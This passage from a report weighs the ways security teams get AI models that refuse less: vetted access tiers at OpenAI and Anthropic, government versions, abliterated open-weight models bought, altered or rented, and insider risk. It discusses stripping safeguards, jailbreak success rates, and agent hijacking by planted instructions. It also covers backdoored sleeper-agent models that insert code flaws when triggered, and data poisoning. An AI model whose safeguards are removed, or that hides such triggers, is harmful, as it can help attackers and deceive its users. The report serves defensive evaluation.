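4. An administrator switches on access for particular staff or for a particular internal project.
5. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a ChatGPT login turn on Daybreak before making a request.
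6. The team sends a test request. OpenAI suggests the React exploit from its May announcement.

Red customers must also enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through the company's identity system. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and by default it accepts API requests only from IP addresses the customer has registered.

Reduced refusals stay off until someone completes the fourth and fifth steps. A company that is approved but skips those steps could discover during an intrusion that it still has the ordinary model. It could also choose the wrong model, because GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. A Blue customer who wants fewer refusals has to use an earlier model such as GPT-6 Sol.

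### Anthropic's Glasswing and verification programme

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by late May. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

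The company argued that it couldn't release the model generally because no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse. It also expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders needed a head start. OpenAI disagreed with choosing defenders by hand. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher there, told reporters in April, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." A short list of defenders protects widely used software and limits the number of accounts that could leak the model's abilities, but it leaves out a town hospital that faces the same attackers and can pass an identity check.

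Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which reduced blocks on some of its models. Before October, the program covered Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.7, and Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It did not cover Fable, which probably explains why Cisco Talos had most of its Fable runs blocked despite having a verified account.

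In August, Anthropic began offering the abilities of Mythos 5 without giving customers the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a fixed type of result, such as a list of suggested patches, so customers cannot request an exploit. This is enough for a company that wants its code fixed, but it does not help a penetration tester, who needs to direct the attack.

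On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community, the new programme absorbed Glasswing. The table lists Anthropic's tiers beside OpenAI's.

| Tier | Main work covered | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
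| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised attack testing, vulnerability research | Organisations |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

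Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. An in-house red team must document its company's security programme, name its leader and show its competence, for example through testers' certifications or a redacted report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. In all three tiers, it forbids denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent.

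Anthropic learns more from this vetting about the customer than about each request. A certified tester who exceeds the agreed scope will look much like one who stays within it, at least until someone examines the activity.

By December 2026, the two companies had partly swapped access policies. Independent bug hunters can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with reduced blocks on defensive work, while OpenAI offers its most capable cyber model only to approved organisations.

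### Versions for governments

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a custom set of models for US agencies that handle classified information. According to The Washington Times (2025), the company said these models refuse less when handling classified material. That change could be modest, because a model that no longer refuses to process a document because of its secrecy markings might still decline many of the questions about weapons and terrorism that FitzGerald and colleagues collected.

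The evidence about OpenAI is more contentious. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the company's Pentagon contract, which the publication obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. That version lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver and defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify which requests they should answer.

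OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the signed contract omits it. A Pentagon spokesperson also says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. Another document shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February 2026 to the contents of a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed text was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. The agreement for classified networks, signed on 27 February, also has a section headed Mission Models, but the section's text is entirely blacked out.

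The Pentagon clearly wanted such a model. Whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one is unresolved.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the company says it is not providing models with their "guardrails off". Both statements leave room for a middle option, in which OpenAI trains a model to refuse very little but still runs classifiers around it.

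### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US government networks, is part of the Defense Department. The department moved to cut off Anthropic in February 2026, but Axios later reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of the sources said use was also spreading elsewhere in the department. It was unclear how the NSA used the model, but other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for weaknesses.

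In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described how Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that The Economist repeated the remark, and that the magazine's defence editor later posted that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work was a red-teaming exercise to test internal networks.

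The correction makes clear that nobody lost control of the model, but not how many systems the red team got into. The public evidence is a senator's memory of a conversation and an unnamed official's objection to it. Neither is a sound basis for estimating what Mythos can do to a classified network.

### Who decides what a military model declines

The Pentagon has tried to set its own rules for how it uses AI models, whereas commercial customers accept the developer's rules or go elsewhere. Its policy is to contract only with AI companies that allow "any lawful use", which would make the law, rather than a supplier's preferences, the limit on what the military does with a model. According to Axios, some defence officials believe Anthropic's resistance proved that the company couldn't be relied on when the military needed it.

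Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the law hasn't caught up with AI surveillance (Amodei, 2026). The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models aren't reliable enough. He accepts that the military makes military decisions and says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

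These exceptions restrict how a model is used, and refusals could enforce them only partly. A model given a batch of location records may be unable to tell whether an analyst is tracking a foreign spy or thousands of ordinary Americans. To enforce such a limit, a developer also needs a contract, some ability to see how people use the model, and the ability to withdraw the model.

On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but says it kept three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it adds little to existing rules. A 2 March amendment goes further on surveillance by barring deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data, which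 directly addresses Amodei's example. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

OpenAI's stronger protections are practical. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on weapons or other equipment in the field, operates its own classifiers and keeps security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI argues that this makes its red lines easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The Intercept counters that the deal permits any use the government considers legal. The contract's wording favours The Intercept's argument on weapons but supports it less on surveillance. The practical protections depend on OpenAI's willingness to stop a customer that insists it is acting lawfully.

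Khlaaf objects to the arrangement for a different reason, arguing that companies shouldn't make wartime decisions that are ultimately a state's responsibility. That criticism applies whether a supplier relaxes safeguards or insists on them.

The Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, designate it a "supply chain risk" and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since they treat Claude as both dangerous and essential. The government then made the designation under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November article by the law firm Herbert Smith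 Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute therefore centres on the developer's ability to switch the model off. A developer can justify loosening a model because it can still intervene, but a military customer may see that ability as a reason not to depend on the model. Amodei offers some reassurance by promising to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier if it drops Anthropic, though such a promise is less secure than having the weights.

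### Where the arrangement breaks down

Vetting can take longer than an emergency lasts, so teams have to apply well before an incident. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand is making Red Team reviews slower. It has no target for Specialized Access. An applicant for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime, which helps with malware analysis but not with an exploit that the lower tier blocks. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification.

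Approval from one developer does not stop another developer's models from refusing. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that OpenAI's Daybreak Blue fixes the gap that locked out Hugging Face's responders. However, the models that refused those responders were Anthropic's.

Both developers approve internal work first, which creates an extra obstacle for consultants. An organisation that hires outside testers can't simply lend them its account. Anthropic requires security firms to apply separately before using the programme for clients, who may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI directs such firms to a partner programme.

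The customer's data, which may include working passwords, unpublished flaws or a client's source code, also leaves its premises. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff review exchanges that automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in return for models without their filters, though some filters remain. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can avoid retention for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats zero data retention as a separate arrangement. For GPT-6 Cyber it generally also requires what it calls Private Safety Processing, so customers should expect some safety checks even if OpenAI doesn't retain their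 data.

Users can lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse. If a company exceeds its user limit for Red Team Access, Anthropic suspends that access in all the company's workspaces until the number of users falls. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee readmission. It will also withdraw the first GPT-5.5-Cyber model from its API in February 2027, so teams that built tools around the model will have to retest them on a replacement.

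The largest interruption came in June 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and directed it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two anonymous people told Defense One that parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, though one thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who disputed Warner's account also said that the agency's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

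OpenAI released its improved GPT-5.5-Cyber the same month, so a company with accounts at both developers could have continued some of its work. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again by 21 August, through its code-scanning product. A second supplier protects against disruption at the first, but both companies are American and a broader order could cover both. Only a model on the organisation's own machines would keep running under such an order, and for most organisations that means an open-weight model.

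## Refusal-removed open models: downloading, altering or renting one

An organisation can download a model that a stranger has already altered, alter an official copy itself, or pay a company to run an altered model for it. Anyone who downloads or alters a model holds the weights, so no supplier can switch it off. A renter depends on a supplier, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers do, but may face far less vetting than they do.

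The choice matters more now that open-weight models are close to the best restricted ones at hacking. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks. The company had found the model better at discovering security flaws than planned and wanted to harden it first (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic's researchers then compared the model with their company's restricted Mythos Preview. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 harder tasks, which involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none.

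Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has reason to stress the danger of a free rival model. But CAISI had already called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Downloading a stranger's copy

An organisation can download an already altered model for free, without knowing how to alter one itself. If it runs the model on its own machines, nobody else sees the prompts. However, it is difficult to find out who made the model.

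Two Hugging Face accounts, rbinrs and kepom, each offer an abliterated GLM-5, an earlier model in the series. Their descriptions, both titled *GLM-5 Abliterated (BF16)*, have the same text, including the line "wont recommend using this, please let me know if u do". One person may run both accounts, or one account may have copied the other. The descriptions don't show who edited the model, or whether the warning is a joke or an admission that the edit went badly.

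The uploader is also unlikely to accept responsibility. The access terms on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 QuantTrio Abliterated* page put the risk on the downloader and name New York courts for any dispute. If a downloaded model damages a client's system, the company that used it would have to answer to the client, and might know only the uploader's username if it tried to recover its losses. Strangers' uploads seldom come with a good record of where the model came from and who changed it. In *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*, Mitch Ashley of the research firm Futurum calls redistributed models a supply-chain problem and says companies need this kind of record, known as provenance.

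### Altering an official copy

A team that does the editing itself can start from the developer's own files and knows exactly what it changed. It can also repeat the work when a new version comes out. According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200 in Anthropic's study.

Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that the original model scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while Anthropic's abliterated copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Abliteration did not significantly reduce the model's abilities, which is the more useful finding for an honest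 security team.

Running the model costs much more than altering it. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 GB and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence rather than the permissive MIT licence common for open software, so a company should check that the terms allow what it plans to do with the altered copy.

An organisation that chooses a model, removes its refusals in-house and runs it is clearly responsible for what the model does and can't plausibly blame a supplier.

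Some security firms would rather fine-tune an existing model, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, such as past exploit work or good phishing exercises. Unlike abliteration, it can teach the model new skills, so a firm can tailor the model to the services it sells. It requires good examples and people who know how to train a model, and it can change behaviour beyond the intended tasks. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that training on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. A firm that fine-tunes for penetration testing should therefore check what else the model has stopped refusing.

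### Renting from Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025, sells access to altered models over the internet. On 31 August 2026, it launched an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, three days after Z.ai published the model's weights. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that the company does not offer the altered weights for download. It therefore holds the weights, processes every prompt and can cut a customer off. OpenAI has much the same control over GPT-5.6-Cyber, but Abliteration.ai asks far less of its customers.

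The company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, is aimed at red teams, trust-and-safety staff, machine-learning researchers, people who generate training data, and defence and government contractors. Software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models works with the service once the customer changes the web address and the API key. *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse* advertises exploits for checking patches, malware analysis and phishing variants for red-team exercises. One early use was testing banks' AI agents.

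A co-founder, named only as Devon in SC Media's account, argues that defenders have to reproduce what bad actors do and that the service lets them "move as fast as possible". This argument is fair for phishing exercises and attacks on an organisation's own agents, which no unaltered model may be willing to help with. It is weaker for much of the rest of the list, such as investigating logs, which hosted models now rarely refuse to do. In the site's demonstration, a model refuses to write a script that lists the user accounts on a company network, but the site doesn't name the model, so readers can't check whether any current model would refuse.

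The case is weakest for the cheaper model that the company launched on 23 October, an altered version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Kassianik and colleagues had found that a close relative of V4.1 Flash, the unaltered V4 Flash, refused none of their hacking puzzles. A penetration tester could probably rent the unaltered V4.1 Flash from an ordinary host and get the same help.

#### The customer's rules

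The company sells customers a configurable filter, in effect their own classifier, instead of imposing restrictions itself. According to its documentation, *Policy Gateway*, the filter sits between the customer's software and the model and checks every request and response. It can allow, refuse, rewrite, partly redact or escalate a request, and it sends the reason to the customer's logging system.

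*LLMs for Security Teams* includes a sample policy for a red-team engagement. The policy allows exploit writing and vulnerability analysis, but escalates phishing templates and anything outside the scope. The gateway redacts passwords and personal data. Each user gets two million tokens (fragments of words) a day, worth about $10 at the advertised price. Customers can try a policy in "shadow mode" before enforcing it. This is sensible, because a badly written rule could bring back the interruptions they were paying to avoid.

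An organisation with a clear written scope could make good use of the gateway. For instance, it could permit exploits for one client's systems and have a manager review every phishing message. But the gateway is a paid add-on, so a customer who wants no rules can choose not to buy it. The sample policy also lists approved phrases, including "penetration testing" and "red team exercise". If the gateway gives these phrases much weight, a dishonest user can type them, just as the attackers in Talos's study told models that they had permission.

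#### What the company itself forbids

A few limits apply to every customer. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The company's terms require explicit written authorisation for any system a customer targets, and it says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. By default it doesn't keep prompts or answers, which must make abuse harder to investigate.

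SC Media reports that the company was working on preventing violence but had not yet introduced robust identity verification. Without it, the company largely relies on customers' promises that they have written authorisation, and a customer it suspends may be able to open another account.

*Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a TechCrunch test, the model agreed to write code to steal passwords from Chrome and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. GPT-5.6-Cyber also accepts a request close to the password one, but OpenAI has vetted the customers who use it. Agreeing to the pathogen request is harder to defend, since none of the security work Abliteration lists calls for it. The company could filter biology requests for all users without hindering penetration testers.

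#### The critics

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert cited by SC Media, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, told his followers that the launch was a "nightmare scenario" that would start a grey market in such services. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is alarmed mainly that American companies can sell access to dangerous abilities "without any regulation". Gizmodo notes that the federal scheme for checking new models before release is voluntary and exempts open-source ones.

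Wright objects that the cheaper model came out in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Administrators were still rushing to install the fix. Defenders needed help that week, but attackers hoping to reach unpatched sites first wanted it too, and the company had no good way to tell the two groups apart.

How much the service adds to misuse depends on what criminals can already get for free. McGuire's point about regulation holds regardless, because a hosting company is much easier to regulate than a file that thousands of people have copied. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes obligations that would apply to companies that run models for others, including this one.

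Amahadeen's market already exists. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sells abliterated GLM-5.3 from several hosts under a single model name and, by default, chooses the host for the customer. Two requests sent a minute apart could go to copies that different people altered in different ways. A security team that uses such a router should set it to use a single host, because otherwise the team may test one altered copy and then use another.

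### Checking a model before use

A team should first check who published the model, because an impostor can be easy to miss. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the French company Mithril Security describes editing an open model, GPT-J-6B, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploading it under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. On a standard test for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. The safest way to get an official model is to follow the link from the developer's own website. For a stranger's altered copy, the team can look for a long record of earlier work, a description of the method and a way to contact the person responsible.

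The next check is the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing even one number in the weights changes the hash. If the hash matches the one the publisher lists, the file arrived intact and nobody has swapped it since. A match is not evidence that the publisher is honest. Hashes also can't link an abliterated file to its original, because abliteration changes the weights.

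A more demanding check is to compare the two sets of weights piece by piece. Abliteration normally changes only some of the model's matrices (large tables of numbers), each in a mathematically simple way, so any other difference needs an explanation. This check would catch a model that somebody had also retrained, but it could miss a small malicious edit, since the method behind *PoisonGPT* also makes a mathematically simple change. It also works poorly if the uploader has compressed the weights. A team able to do the comparison properly could probably make its own altered copy instead, with less risk.

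#### Files that run code

A model file in the older pickle format can harm the computer that opens it, because the file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models* (2024), from the software security company JFrog, reported about 100 models with malicious content on Hugging Face. One opened a connection that would let an outsider control the machine, but the address it contacted belonged to a research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models, packed in an unusual way, that Hugging Face's scanner for pickle files had not flagged.

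The safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only numbers and labels. Z.ai offers the *GLM-5.3* weights in this format on its own page for the model. A team can accept only this format and refuse to run any code that comes with a model unless somebody has read it.

The chat template, a small script that arranges a conversation before the model sees it, is another risk. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Pillar Security, 2025) shows that an attacker can hide instructions in the template without changing the model's weights. But the template is short and readable, and a team can replace it with the official one.

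#### Lost ability

Abliterated copies of the same model can differ a lot. Young (2025) compared four abliteration tools on 16 fairly small models. Scores on a school mathematics test rose by up to 1.5 percentage points or fell by up to 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. FitzGerald and colleagues likewise found that heavier edits reduced their military model's ability more.

A comparison on the website of FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, suggests one way the damage occurs. It measures how often each of four altered copies of GLM-4.7, an older Z.ai model, returned an empty answer to a mathematics question.

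| Extent of the alteration | Empty answers |
|---|---|
| Narrow, with three types of component changed | 4.9% |
| Three types, changed throughout the model | 5.3% |
| Broad, with eight types changed | 11.8% |
| Changes that include the parts that route work inside the model | 49.2% |

The altered models could still do the mathematics, but they reasoned at such length that they ran out of the space allowed for an answer. A team that saw only the final scores might wrongly conclude that the models had lost their mathematical ability. An agent with a fixed budget might fail in the same way halfway through an investigation. A larger budget would help, but it would make the agent more expensive to run.

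A team can find out what else the alteration changed by running its own tasks on the original and the altered copy, with the same settings, and counting wrong answers, empty answers and time taken as well as refusals. The tasks should include some decisions unrelated to security, because Fafuła measured a shift in share-price predictions. Abliteration.ai says that its method changes only refusal. Anthropic's result for its own altered GLM-5.3 makes that plausible, but Anthropic tested a different copy, and a renter can't inspect the weights of the Abliteration.ai model to check.

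### Hidden triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or date, and then does something its maker chose. For a security team, the worst case might be a model that writes secure code in every test but adds a vulnerability when its input identifies a certain client.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained backdoored models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. Training them on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. If retraining can't dependably remove a backdoor, there is little reason to expect abliteration to. A team that alters an official copy itself avoids the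 risk of tampering by a malicious third party, but keeps any backdoor already in the original.

The original developer might not know that a model has a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, a behaviour that is much easier to plant than subtle sabotage. Still, developers train on text from all over the internet, and one person could write 250 documents.

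Testing can't rule out a backdoor, because it finds one only if somebody tries the trigger, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will reveal. They also showed that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who holds the weights, but only in some simple kinds of network, so inspecting a language model's weights may still work. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) had striking success detecting from a model's internal state when it was about to misbehave. They had planted the backdoors deliberately, though, and warned that naturally arising deception might be harder to detect.

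All of this evidence about hidden triggers comes from models that researchers sabotaged. It shows that the attack works, but not how often anyone has used it on the models that security teams download. Strangers did upload the malicious pickle files, so a sensible team would check file formats first. It would then assume that some risk of a trigger remains, have a person review the code the model writes, and limit what the model can reach.

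### Chinese models in security work

Much of the worry about hidden behaviour concerns China, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December. Renting GLM-5.3 from Abliteration.ai, a company in California, still means using a Chinese model.

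On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. In a report covered by The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They also warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. The recommendations are not law, but a security firm with federal clients has good reason to find out now which of its tools depend on a Chinese model.

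Wright recounts that in July, after reports that the administration was considering a ban on using Chinese open models in the United States, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter defending open weights. He argued that they let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, and that having many people examine a model makes effective safeguards more likely. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The split closely follows commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to everybody while OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models. Huang's argument about scrutiny is weaker for weights than for ordinary software, where a reviewer can read the harmful line of code.

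#### What the risk consists of

Running a Chinese model on one's own isolated machines doesn't send data to China; that concern applies to services hosted there. The model itself could still behave badly, and there is some evidence of this risk.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike (2025), reports that about 19% of the code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had serious flaws under normal conditions. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested it was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The extra flaws are a problem for the customer whatever the cause, so a team could run a similar test on its own model, replacing Tibet with the names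 of its clients and their countries.

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. The DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. A team that wants a model without refusals is unlikely to be concerned by that compliance rate, but it should be concerned about the risk of hijacking, because an agent that analyses malware regularly reads text written by attackers. Both results are more than a year old, so the team should repeat the hijacking test on whatever model it plans to use.

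Political censorship is easier to deal with. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, announced in July that it had removed the topic restrictions from two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, while keeping their refusals of harmful requests. Its *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) uses "uncensored" in almost the opposite sense from sellers of abliterated models. An intelligence analyst who wants straight answers about Taiwan may need only a model like these.

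#### American and European alternatives

Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* reports 1 trillion parameters, which implies hardware demands at least as heavy as GLM-5.3's.

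Coding scores are a poor guide to hacking ability. In Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on finding known flaws, slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. A team choosing between Ergo, Large 4 and GLM-5.3 would need to test all three on its own exploit tasks.

The newest Chinese model isn't necessarily the best choice for this work either, because abliteration can't restore knowledge that a developer has left out of training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

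EdgeRunner Medium, which is built on a Mistral model and was not abliterated, answered nearly as many of the veterans' questions as DeepSeek R1 did. A Western military supplier therefore loses little by avoiding Chinese weights for answering soldiers' questions. The loss is probably larger for exploit development, and a firm without government clients might reasonably accept GLM-5.3 on an isolated network, with a person checking its code. A federal contractor would be wiser to start with Ergo or Large 4 and measure how much performance it loses.

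### The three routes side by side

The table assumes that an organisation which downloads or alters a model also runs it on its own hardware.

| | Download a stranger's altered copy | Alter an official copy in-house | Rent an altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The organisation, the uploader and anyone else who downloads them | The organisation | The host |
| Who sees the prompts | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation and, at least while processing them, the host |
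| Who can switch it off | The organisation | The organisation | The host or the organisation |
| Who answers for harm | In practice the organisation, since the uploader may be untraceable | The organisation | Mainly the organisation; the host's duties are unsettled |
| What it must take on trust | The original developer and the uploader | The original developer | The original developer and the host |
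| Checks it can make | Hashes, file formats, comparison with the original, its own tests | The same, with a full record of the alteration | Its own tests only |
| Main cost | Hardware and checking | Hardware and skilled staff | Fees, and dependence on the host |

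## Who may use the model, and the risk from insiders

An organisation that runs a model whose refusals have been removed has to choose which insiders may use it. Insiders are employees, contractors and anyone else with legitimate access to the organisation's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic check customers' identities before loosening a model's restrictions, but when an organisation runs a model on its own servers, no outsider checks the users' identities.

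### What a refusal stops an insider from doing

Removing refusals takes away one obstacle to misuse, but this matters least for a disloyal employee who plans ahead, because even an unaltered GLM-5.2 would probably have written the exploit if the employee had not revealed its purpose.

Refusals do more to stop a curious employee. Someone who wonders whether the model could get into a former employer's email may ask it directly. An ordinary model will usually refuse, and many people would then give up, but an abliterated model will probably start trying to get in.

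Refusals only occasionally prevent mistakes by careless staff. A model that declines to attack live addresses would catch some mistyped targets, but Jones and colleagues found that agents rarely check a target and then refuse.

More people could also do damage. Happe and colleagues argue that only people with enough skill could run older attack tools and interpret the results, and that agents have sharply reduced the skill needed. Anyone with a login to the model might now attempt an attack that once required a trained penetration tester. Refusals probably matter more for these less skilled users, who are less able to break a malicious job into innocent-looking technical steps.

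Having the user approve each of the agent's steps doesn't replace the lost refusals. Happe and colleagues call such approval a safety measure rather than a security measure. It helps an honest user prevent accidents, but a dishonest one can approve an attack on someone who never consented. A May 2026 client alert from the law firm Akerman similarly treats an organisation's own governance as the main safeguard for any model it runs locally.

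### Four ways an insider can cause harm

An insider can misuse the organisation's model, steal it, steal its output, or avoid it by running another copy at home. Refusals affect these acts differently.

| Act | What the organisation stands to lose | Would refusals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model outside an authorised test | Control over whom it attacks | Sometimes, against curious or careless users |
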